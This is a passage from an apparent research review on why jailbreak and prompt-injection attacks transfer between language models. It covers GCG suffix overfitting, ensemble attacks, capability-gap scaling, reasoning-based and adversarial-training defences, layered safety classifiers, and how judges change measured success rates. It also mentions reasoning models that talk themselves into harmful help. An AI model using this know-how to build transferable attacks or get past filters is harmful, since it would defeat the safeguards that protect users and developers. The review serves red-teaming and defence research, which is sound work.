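$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{tail}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rp}}$$

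The first term covers the few opening words that show the model has agreed to help. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tail}}$ covers the rest of the required text, including its formatting. Models differ a lot in this part. For example, one may put "Step 1" in bold while another leaves it plain. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rp}}$ is the extra loss from requiring a response pattern that the model would not naturally use.

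Yang and colleagues removed the last two demands and tested the new prompts on 200 HarmBench requests. These are the results with Llama-3 8B as the source:

| Model | Standard GCG | Extra demands removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B (source) | 31.5% | 85.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-2 7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
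| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |

The average success rate over the seven targets rose from 18.4% to 50.3%, but success on the source rose almost as steeply. The average target rate was 58% of the source rate before the change and 59% after it. The new attack was therefore much stronger on both the source and the targets, but it lost about the same share of its success in transfer, which doesn't suggest less overfitting. With Llama-2 as the source, however, this ratio rose from 40% to 64%, which does suggest less overfitting.

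Yang and colleagues provide better evidence by varying how much of the required reply the loss covered. As it covered more, success fell from 85% to 72% on the source model and from 21% to 2.5% on Llama-2. On Qwen2, a much easier target, success stayed near 87%. Fitting the reply more exactly therefore reduced success most on a hard target.

### Fitting the source too closely

If overfitting is the problem, a more thorough search should sometimes produce prompts that do better on the source model and worse on others. Consistent with this, Nurlanov and colleagues found that longer suffixes worked best on Llama-2, the model used to optimise them, but shorter ones transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. A longer suffix gives the search more freedom to fit details of the source model.

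*JailBound* (2026) also points to overfitting. It compared prompts from the points that scored highest on the source model, Qwen2.5 14B, with prompts from points where the source's safety behaviour was most sensitive to change. The highest-scoring prompts transferred less well, with success rates of 48% against 65% for the other set on Qwen2.5 32B, and 34% against 48% on Llama-3.1 8B. Overfitting is the suggested reason, although the two sets differed in more than how heavily they had been optimised.

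In a related result, *AnchorRep* (2026) found that poorly optimised GCG suffixes worked on new requests 71% of the time, and suggests that heavily optimised suffixes overfit the request they were made for. The test used only 15 suffixes and measured transfer between requests. A suffix could overfit one request and still work on another model, so the result supports overfitting to a model only by analogy.

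How well a jailbreak transfers also depends on the type of attack. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results for prompts that had worked on the open model Qwen3 8B and were then sent unchanged to two closed reasoning models. GCG suffixes succeeded 2.0% of the time on o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while PAIR's prompts succeeded 18.7% and 27.3% of the time. PAIR writes in ordinary language, which leaves it less room to exploit one network's peculiarities. But a filter that detects nonsense text, such as GCG's suffixes, would produce a similar gap, and these results aren't enough to separate the two causes.

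### Attacks on a model's internal geometry

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish data-space attacks, which change a model's input, from representation-space attacks, which change its internal representation of that input. They argue that representation-space attacks transfer only when two models arrange their representations in nearly the same way.

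They prove this for a simple case. A network turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $w$ holds the weights of the final step. A second network uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $Q^{T}w$ instead, for some invertible matrix $Q$. The $Q$s cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack on the input therefore transfers perfectly. An attacker who adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation gets

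$$\text{change in the first network} = w \cdot \delta, \qquad \text{change in the second} = w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

These are equal only if $Q$ leaves that effect unchanged. For example, suppose the representation is two-dimensional and the first network's output depends only on the horizontal coordinate. An attack that pushes the representation one unit to the right changes the output by 1. If the second network stores the same information rotated by 90 degrees, its output depends only on the vertical coordinate, so the same push doesn't change it.

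Real representations have thousands of dimensions. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the most effective attack on the first network has an average effect of zero on the second, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$ times its effect on the first. For $H = 4096$ that is about 1.6%, and the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on language models with "soft prompts", sequences of continuous vectors fed directly into the network in place of typed words. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on independently developed models, but they did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama-3 model that the researchers had fine-tuned to different degrees on three data sets. The average cosine similarity between two models' representations, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, was above 0.9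 for any two of these versions and below 0.05 for independent models.

This has limited bearing on ordinary jailbreaks, because a chat window accepts only text and a black-box attacker can't send it a soft prompt. Gupta and colleagues count GCG suffixes, which are text, among the data-space attacks that can transfer. When they optimised text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models (models that take images as well as text), the success rate of a single suffix ranged from 0 to 100% across 14 other such models. The theory allows for this transfer but doesn't predict which models a suffix will work on.

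### Close relatives and small changes

If a suffix fits the details of the model it was made on, it should transfer best to models that share those details. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested this in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, for indirect prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. They ran GCG on Qwen3 4B, kept 20 tasks on which it had succeeded at least some of the time, and tried the same suffixes on other models. Some suffixes targeted a single task, while "universal" suffixes had to work on many tasks at once.

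| Target model | Single-task suffixes | Universal suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The suffixes kept a substantial part of their effect on other Qwen models but lost almost all of it outside the Qwen family. Universal suffixes did worse than single-task suffixes on the model they were made on, but better on every other Qwen model. On Qwen3 32B, they kept about three quarters of their success rate on that model, while the single-task suffixes kept two fifths. A suffix that has to work on many tasks is less able to exploit the details of any one task.

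Overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole drop on GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues also ran TAP directly on GPT-5, where it succeeded only about 5% of the time, compared with 45% on Qwen3 4B. GPT-5 would therefore have been a hard target for most of the transferred suffixes even without overfitting.

Model family mattered less for the jailbreaks in *JailBound*. Prompts made on Qwen2.5 14B succeeded 36 to 57% of the time on five other Qwen2.5 models and 24 to 50% on four Llama models. The closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the hardest targets, with Gemini models in between. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that a suffix made on Vicuna succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose replies Vicuna was trained on, but much less often on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.

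A fine-tuned version of the source model is even more similar to it, and *One Leak Away* (2025) found that jailbreaks made on a pretrained model often work on its fine-tuned versions. But a small change can stop them. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a set of extra weights, about 16 megabytes on average, to Qwen-2.5 7B, Llama-3 8B and Vicuna 13B. They trained these weights to lead suffix searches into dead ends, or towards suffixes containing tokens that the defender can recognise. They then used Yang and colleagues' attack to optimise suffixes on each unmodified model, and tried those suffixes on the adapted version. The success rate fell to zero for all three models.

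Du and colleagues' scoring complicates the result, because they count a jailbreak as a failure if the suffix contains one of the recognisable tokens. The same attack, run directly on the defended models, produced 91 successful jailbreaks, all of which counted as failures for this reason. This probably matters less for the transferred suffixes, because Du and colleagues classify suffixes made on the unmodified models as untraceable. Most of those zeros are therefore likely to be real failures.

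The number of changed weights doesn't seem to determine whether an attack survives. Gupta's soft prompts survived ordinary fine-tuning, while Du's small adaptation stopped suffixes because its designers had trained it against them. Du's result shows how fragile a suffix can be, but it is also another case in which the target was more robust. Du and colleagues also had less success than Yang when they used Yang's attack on closed models. Suffixes from Llama-3 worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 14% of the time, compared with 72% in Yang's tests, although the two groups used different requests and judges.

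### Optimising on several models at once

The usual remedy for overfitting is more varied training examples, and for a jailbreak that means more source models. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the losses on all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ens}(x) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{L}_{M_j}(x)$$

A suffix that exploits a quirk of one model will do badly on the others, so the search should find weaknesses the models share. This differs from combining attack methods, because the attacker still uses one method and gets one kind of prompt.

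Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used more than 40 open vision-language models to test whether images that make one model comply with harmful requests also work on others. The images jailbroke every model they were optimised on, whether one or several, but had little or no effect on any other, even when the models shared a language model or the component for reading images.

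They found partial transfer only between models with identical pretraining and starting weights but slightly different later training data, and between checkpoints of the same model. A larger ensemble helped only when all its members were "highly similar" to the target, even though ensembles are supposed to benefit from variety.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that these attacks fail to transfer because each model's projector, the component that converts an image into vectors the language model can read, works differently. An adversarial image therefore acts like a representation-space attack. When they optimised directly on the vectors that come after the projector, the attacks transferred. If they are right, the failure of image ensembles is weak evidence about text attacks.

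Later work has also found image jailbreaks that do transfer. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports that images developed on open models got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro, using an extra objective that approximates how other models refuse. In *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026), attacks on closed multimodal models worked better when each target was paired with a matched open source model, such as one from the same developer, than when the pairs were random. This is close to the test Zou and colleagues suggested in 2023, with closed targets, although a shared developer is only a rough sign that two models are alike.

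For text, the strongest results for ensembles come from RAILS. Models from different families usually have different tokenizers, which split text into the tokens a model reads. GCG needs source models that share a tokenizer, so Meade and colleagues could not combine Llama-2 with Gemma. RAILS needs only word probabilities from its source models, so it can score the same suffix on each model with that model's own tokenizer. Nurlanov and colleagues report success rates of 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. They also break down their results by source, which shows how much the ensembles contributed.

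| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 51.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen | 70.7% | 22.0% | 9.8% |
| Llama-2 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3 | 51.2% | 22.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 51.2% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 41.5% | 22.0% |

The best ensemble beat the best single source by nearly 20 points on Gemini and by 12 points on GPT-3.5. On GPT-4, four of the five ensembles tested did no better than a single Llama model. The fifth produced the 22.0% result, but it did worse on GPT-3.5 than Qwen or Llama-2 alone. The headline figures therefore come from choosing the best ensemble separately for each target, which an attacker could do only after trying several.

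The sample also seems small. All these percentages are consistent with 41 requests, which would make the gap between 14.6% and 22.0% on GPT-4 the difference between six requests and nine. Each request also got up to 20 prompts, while most suffixes in the 2023 tables got a single try. All three targets are now old.

RAILS also complicates Yang's explanation, because its search requires an exact match with the specified opening, yet its prompts still transfer fairly well. RAILS may compensate for this strict matching by keeping candidates from many stages of the search, which Nurlanov and colleagues do because the string with the lowest loss may be overfitted.

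### How far both views can be true

The shared-flaw view and the overfitting view mostly answer different questions, though they are often presented as rivals. In Yang's terms, the similarity of two models affects the size of the overlap $F_A \cap F_B$, while the attacker's search method affects whether the resulting prompt falls inside it. Even when two models share many weaknesses, a search on one can produce a prompt that exploits a weakness the other doesn't have.

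The experiments by Angell and colleagues fit this view. Attacks transferred better between similar models, but existing jailbreak strategies, which nobody had tuned to the source model, still transferred far better than newly optimised suffixes. Hofer's results show both effects too. Suffixes worked better on Qwen models than on others, and within the Qwen family, those not fitted to a single task worked better.

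Individual suffixes also vary a great deal, and neither view predicts this variation in detail. Meade and colleagues got very different results from repeated runs of the same search. Ball and colleagues found that success was concentrated around particular requests and suffixes, even within Vicuna or Llama-2. So an average over two or three suffixes can make a source model look much better or worse than it is.

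The two views do have different implications for ensembles. A varied set of source models should help against almost any target if overfitting is the main obstacle, but if resemblance matters most, the attacker needs models like the target and adding others may achieve little. Schaeffer's image experiments favour resemblance, while RAILS gives some support to variety on GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Even when the source models are closely related to the target, adding more soon brings little extra benefit. In *One Leak Away*, going from two fine-tuned source models to three produced only a limited improvement.

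## The view that newer models have become harder to fool

Both explanations so far attribute poor transfer to the attack, which either came from an unsuitable source model or fitted that model too closely. But Hofer and colleagues' prompt-injection attacks rarely worked on GPT-5 even when run on it directly, without transfer, so the target must account for some of the failure.

Four changes could have made newer models harder to fool. Newer models are usually more capable. Their developers may have trained them to reason about safety rules before answering, or trained them on attacks that were already public. The companies that sell them may also add filters and account rules. A new product often combines all four changes, so a failed jailbreak rarely shows which one stopped it.

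### The capability gap

In an attack like PAIR, one language model tries to persuade another to help with a harmful request, so the outcome may depend on which of the two is more capable. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested this on more than 500 pairs of attacker and target, using PAIR and a multi-turn attack called Crescendo. The 22 attackers were open models, which the researchers first fine-tuned not to refuse. The targets also included closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and the researchers kept the better attack's result for each pair.

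Capability here means a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached the best attacker's score of about 62%, then dropped steeply once the target scored higher.

To describe this curve, Panfilov and colleagues convert each score $p$ to a logit, a scale that runs from minus to plus infinity, and subtract the target's logit from the attacker's to get the capability gap $\delta$:

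$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \delta = \mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{attacker}}) - \mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{target}})$$

They then fit a straight line to the success rate on the same scale:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b$$

Their median line has $k = 1.5$ and $b = -0.7$. Suppose an attacker scores 60%, which is a logit of 0.41, and the target scores 80%, a logit of 1.39. The gap is −0.98, so the logit of the success rate is 1.5 × (−0.98) − 0.7, or about −2.17, which converts back to 10%. The same attacker does very differently against other targets:

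| Target's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.81 | 63% |
| 60% | 0 | 33% |
| 80% | −0.98 | 10% |
| 90% | −1.79 | 3% |

The curve for Qwen-2.5 targets also closely matched the results on the closed reasoning models, which the researchers had not used to fit it. All of those models were more capable than every attacker, so these results tested only the lower end of the curve.

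Both Llama-2 models and Llama-3 8B broke the pattern by resisting attackers far more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues attributed this to heavy safety training and left the three models out of the median line. If safety training can make a weak model this robust, it may also explain some of the resistance of strong models, because developers have tended to improve capability and safety training over the same years. Comparing models within one family partly controls for this, but the researchers did not raise a model's capability while holding its safety training fixed.

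Earlier evidence was mixed. Panfilov and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ren and colleagues in which human-like jailbreaks succeeded less often on more capable models. But *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result, also by Ren and colleagues, that models trained with more computing power did worse on jailbreak benchmarks.

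Panfilov and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026. The revision covers more than 600 pairs and finds the same three main trends. Its new title, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, replaces "laws" with "trends", which suits the evidence better. The third trend is that an attacker's success correlates most strongly with its social science scores. This would make sense if the attacks work by persuasion.

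They also used the median line to forecast how human testers will fare, assuming that a person would score 89.8% on the exam. On the 2025 line, such a tester would succeed on a third of requests against an equally capable model, about 14% against a model that scores 95%, and 4% against one that scores 98%. Near the top of the scale, a few questions with wrong answer keys could therefore change the forecast substantially. The forecast also assumes that PAIR and Crescendo resemble human testers, but Panfilov and colleagues point out that when people discover a trick, they reuse it on later requests, which these attacks do not do.

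All of this concerns rerunning a method; the formula makes no prediction for a reused prompt, because a fixed piece of text has no exam score. The formula suggests one reason published methods seem to become less effective over time. Researchers often ran PAIR and its relatives with Vicuna or Mixtral as the attacker, because those models seldom refuse to help. When the attacker stays the same and the target is newer, the gap between them widens and the success rate falls, even if the method itself is no worse.

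### Better attackers

A stronger attacker model should recover some of this lost success. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four reasoning models as attackers. Each received general instructions and a harmful goal from a set of 70, planned its own approach, and held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models. Three judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

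The paper's headline success rate is 97.14%. This means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. It does not mean that an attacker usually won. The results for single attackers, each pooled over all nine targets, ranged widely:

| Attacker | Requests with a top score on at least one target |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% |
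| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% |

When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, no target gave a top-scoring reply to more than about 4% of them, so the conversations made a large difference. But Qwen3 235B failed because it often told the target what it was planning and sometimes forgot its role and began to argue for safety, not because it lacked knowledge.

Newer or more capable targets were not consistently harder to fool either. With all four attackers combined, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to 2 of the 70 requests. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, did so for 33% of requests, about the same as OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini at 34%, while DeepSeek-V3 did so for 90%. Llama 3.1's result, like those of the early Llama models, suggests that a developer's safety training can matter as much as the model's general ability.

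Attack skill can also grow without much change in general ability. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained an attacker, OpenAI's GPT-Red, mainly for prompt injection. They compared the two models on scenarios from the public contest in indirect prompt injection. With a single attempt and no access to the target, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human contestants. It did better when it could query the target and revise its attack, and GPT-Red did much better still. Exam scores would probably not reflect most of the difference between the two models.

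The 2024 survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* cites a more extreme case, in which attackers with only a billion parameters, trained by trial and error, jailbroke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues accept that their formula may not capture such specialists, but they note that attackers trained on one target often do poorly on newer ones. Wallace and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained an attacker without also training the defender. The attacker did well against that defender and worse against others. Overfitting can evidently affect a whole attacker model as well as a single suffix.

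### Training models to reason about the rules

OpenAI introduced its method for teaching models to reason about safety in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). In earlier safety training, developers used their written rules to label good and bad replies, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules, in four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
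2. It gives a model harmful and borderline requests together with the relevant rules, and collects replies in which the written reasoning refers to those rules.
3. It removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
4. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can read the rules scores the replies.

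In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help evading the police and hides the request in a letter-substitution cipher. The o1 model decodes the message in its private reasoning, identifies the attempt to trick it, goes through the policy and refuses. This directly addresses the mismatched generalisation that NIST describes. A model may be able to decode a cipher that its safety training never covered, but if it writes out the decoded request before answering, it can apply the ordinary rules to it.

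Most other safety training seems to leave this kind of knowledge unused. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues found that models with ordinary refusal training performed poorly against unfamiliar jailbreaks. But safety improved substantially when they drew several replies to the same prompt and chose the best. They conclude that the models already contained the knowledge needed to refuse, but that refusal training did not reliably bring it out.

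In the o1 system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI called the o1 models its most robust to date. It was comparing them with models such as GPT-4o, which differed from o1 in more than safety training. Zaremba and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. They kept the weights of o1-preview and o1-mini fixed and varied only how long the models reasoned, without training them on the attacks.

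On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading instructions inserted, longer reasoning pushed the success rate of most attacks towards zero. It also helped against a collection of 35 known jailbreaks. But when an attacker model had up to 25 attempts to reword a harmful request freely, it usually succeeded within a few, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues do not regard this as a failure of robustness, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent and asked for information that also has innocent uses. OpenAI's policy may allow such requests, and longer reasoning doesn't help much when the policy leaves the answer open.

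In their experiment, 40 human testers found 20 working jailbreaks for o1-preview at each of five reasoning levels. The researchers then tested whether each jailbreak transferred to the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Jailbreaks from other levels that worked | Average attempts to find a new jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
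| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

Longer reasoning roughly halved the success of reused prompts. Source and target had identical weights, so a difference between networks can't explain the drop, but the origin of the prompts may explain part of it. The prompts reused at the lowest reasoning level all came from higher levels, while those reused at the highest level all came from lower ones. The samples are also small, at 80 prompts per level, and the top three levels had nearly identical results.

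The benefit is less clear for open models. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35% with the shortest. But longer reasoning hardly changed how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3 8B, for example, refused about 70% at every length. These requests were not disguised, so the test doesn't show whether longer reasoning would have helped the models recognize disguised ones.

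Wu and colleagues also found that reasoning becomes a liability if the attacker can read it. Suppose each token of the reasoning has at least a small chance $p$ of revealing something forbidden. The chance of at least one leak in $L$ tokens is then

$$\Pr(\text{leak}) \ge 1 - (1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, this comes to 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real leaks are not spread so evenly, but the experiments showed the same trend. When the researchers judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, the share of harmful requests that the models handled safely fell by 20 to 40% as the reasoning grew longer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually hide the full reasoning, so most black-box attackers cannot use these leaks, but someone who downloads an open reasoning model can read all of its reasoning.

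Training a model to reason does not teach it to reason about safety. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models trained to reason about mathematics or code could justify helping with plainly harmful requests, for instance by assuming that the user had a harmless purpose. Deliberative alignment aims to prevent this, but it may leave some of the base model's behaviour in place. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces the unsafe behaviour that remains after this training to the base model.

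The protection may also depend on the attacker's access to the model. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, the benefit of longer reasoning shrinks when attackers have the model's gradients or can send it images, though the paper argues that some benefit remains. Longer reasoning therefore works best against attackers who can only send text to a closed model.

### Training on known attacks

A prompt may fail on a new model simply because the developer included it, or something very like it, in the training data. This is adversarial training, which Zaremba and colleagues write as

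$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{t \in T} L\big(f(t(x)),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ is the right response, and $T$ is the set of disguises that the developer knows about. For each request, training reduces the model's loss $L$ under the most damaging disguise in $T$. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to keep the sawing trick secret and trains it on requests disguised as stories and ciphers. If a user then disguises the request as a crossword, this training doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will keep the secret, because crosswords are not in $T$. Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which developers train against the known attacks and attackers find new ones.

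The clearest direct evidence concerns prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues report that models quickly overfit to small sets of known attacks and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. They also trained an attacker and a defender against each other in a controlled setting. The attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and the attacker then found another. But the defender's results on separate tests rose fairly steadily over the whole run, which suggests that enough rounds of training on specific attacks did produce some general robustness.

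OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red in the same way to train GPT-5.6, and had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. One type of attack imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model mistakes an attacker's instructions for its own plan. With both models set to reason at length, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Reasoning alone therefore gave GPT-5.1 very little protection against them, and the training against GPT-Red probably accounts for most of the improvement.

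Wallace and colleagues then tested whether the training also protected against attacks it had not covered. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and they also held back whole types of task from training. Average resistance on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%, which suggests the model had learned much more than to recognise known prompts, though many attacks still succeeded. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the contest, and the one apparent success was a grading error.

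The model with that perfect score still failed against some of the harder attacks, so a test with old prompts reveals little. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. This is a much better test than replaying old prompts, but GPT-Red had also supplied the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on. An attacker with a different style might find weaknesses that GPT-Red never tested.

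These results for GPT-5.6 all concern prompt injection, and GPT-Red had less practice at jailbreaks, so extending the results to jailbreaks is an inference. Work by Wang and colleagues offers some more direct support, since refusal training that generalises poorly to unfamiliar jailbreaks should leave old prompts failing and new ones working. The persona template that OpenAI had probably patched by the time of *JailbreakBench* also fits this pattern. But developers don't always train against public jailbreaks. An old one from social media still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

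When a published prompt works on its source model but fails on the target, a researcher can't tell from that result alone whether the target's developer trained on known attacks or the prompt was overfitted to the source model. To separate these explanations, a researcher could make a batch of prompts with the same method and source model, publish half of them before the developer trains its next model, and keep the rest secret. If both halves fail equally often on the new model, training on the specific published prompts can't be the reason.

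### Filters, monitoring and account bans

The defences discussed so far are inside the model. Commercial products add others around it, such as filters, which an attack developed on a bare source model did not have to get past during development. GCG, for instance, does not optimise its prompts to evade filters.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, describe a common arrangement with one classifier in front of the model and another behind it. The input classifier gives the prompt $q$ a harm score $f_q(q)$, and the output classifier gives the reply $m(q)$ a score $f_r(m(q))$. The user receives

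$$\begin{cases} m(q) & \text{if } f_q(q) < t_q \text{ and } f_r(m(q)) < t_r \\ \text{nothing} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $t_q$ and $t_r$ are the highest scores that the developer will tolerate. In the magician example, a request for a story about an old magician and an apprentice might pass the input classifier, since it looks like creative writing. The reply contains the whole method, however, so the output classifier can block it no matter how well the prompt disguised its purpose.

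The layers' effects can multiply. Suppose an attack gets a harmful reply from the bare model 60% of the time. If the input classifier misses 20% of its prompts and the output classifier misses 30% of the harmful replies, the attack succeeds 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3.6% of the time, if the layers fail independently. A researcher who saw only the two success rates could easily conclude that the product's model was far more robust than the bare model, even if they were the same model.

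McKenzie and colleagues measured the effect of filters by placing various classifiers around the same model, Qwen3 14B, so any change in the success rate came from the filters. They tried three existing attacks. The most effective was PAP, which uses persuasion techniques to reword a request, but it got nothing past the best pair of classifiers on a set of clearly harmful requests. The conditions favoured the defence, because the researchers let the classifiers block 15% of harmless prompts, more than most products could accept. Many of the other classifiers still did badly, so having a filter doesn't necessarily make a product well protected. Researchers have also defeated layered filters with attacks designed for that purpose.

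McKenzie and colleagues report that Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 with layers of this kind and that OpenAI did the same for GPT-5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes how human testers probed a system defended by a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight harmful questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was classed as a high-risk vulnerability.

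That standard demands more of the attacker than an ordinary success rate, which counts each request separately. An attack that worked on a different question each time could have a respectable success rate without ever qualifying as universal. The testers could, however, adapt their attacks to the actual filters, which is impossible when a prompt is developed on a source model without them. McKenzie and colleagues warn that time-limited testing may still severely overestimate a system's security.

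Tests without filters can overstate how often attacks would succeed against the deployed product. Wallace and colleagues note that their attack success rates are higher than real attackers would achieve, because they left out OpenAI's other safeguards. Results for a model and for the product built on it can therefore differ widely, even with the same prompts.

The effect of monitoring and account bans on transfer is again an inference from how the attacks work. PAIR may send dozens of queries for a single request, and most are failed attempts at something forbidden, which gives a monitoring system plenty of evidence. If the company closes the account after ten queries, the attack loses most of its query budget. A reused prompt needs only one query, so bans should do much less to stop it the first time. Monitoring and bans would therefore mainly hinder attackers who rerun a method, which is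 otherwise their best option when a prompt doesn't transfer.

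## How judges and attempt limits change the measured success rate

A success rate depends on the judge and the number of attempts as well as the model, so the drop explained so far may not be entirely real. If an old paper counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and a new one counts only full answers, the new paper will report a lower rate even if the models are equally easy to jailbreak. Extra attempts can also raise a weak attack's success rate enough to look like a recovery from that drop.

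### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues measured both effects on three small open models, Llama-2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. They ran eight attacks on the same 50 AdvBench requests and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching looked only for refusal phrases. A classifier, which earlier researchers had trained on human preferences between pairs of replies, rated each reply's risk. Finally, the language model Qwen3 30B followed the written rules of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that also scores how useful an answer is. These are the success rates over all three models:

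| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 30B with StrongREJECT rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
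| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance placed before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranks first under two of the judges and last under the third. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final replies to this attack and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help the attacker.

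The judges differ in more than strictness, since DeepInception scored zero with the classifier and 37% with the StrongREJECT rules. Without human labels for each reply, we can't tell which judge was wrong. PAP's high score also calls for some caution, because Qwen3 30B both wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the results.

The choice of judge also changes how far apart two models seem to be. In this case, the looser judge, keyword matching, made the models look more alike than they were. By keyword matching, repeated rewording succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 100% on Qwen3 8B. Under the StrongREJECT rules, it succeeded 64% of the time on Vicuna and 4% on Qwen3 8B. Averaged over all eight attacks, the keyword rate was 87% on Vicuna, 74% on Qwen3 8B and 45% on Llama-2, while the StrongREJECT rate was 47%, 23% and 10%, respectively.

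### Scoring usefulness as well as refusal

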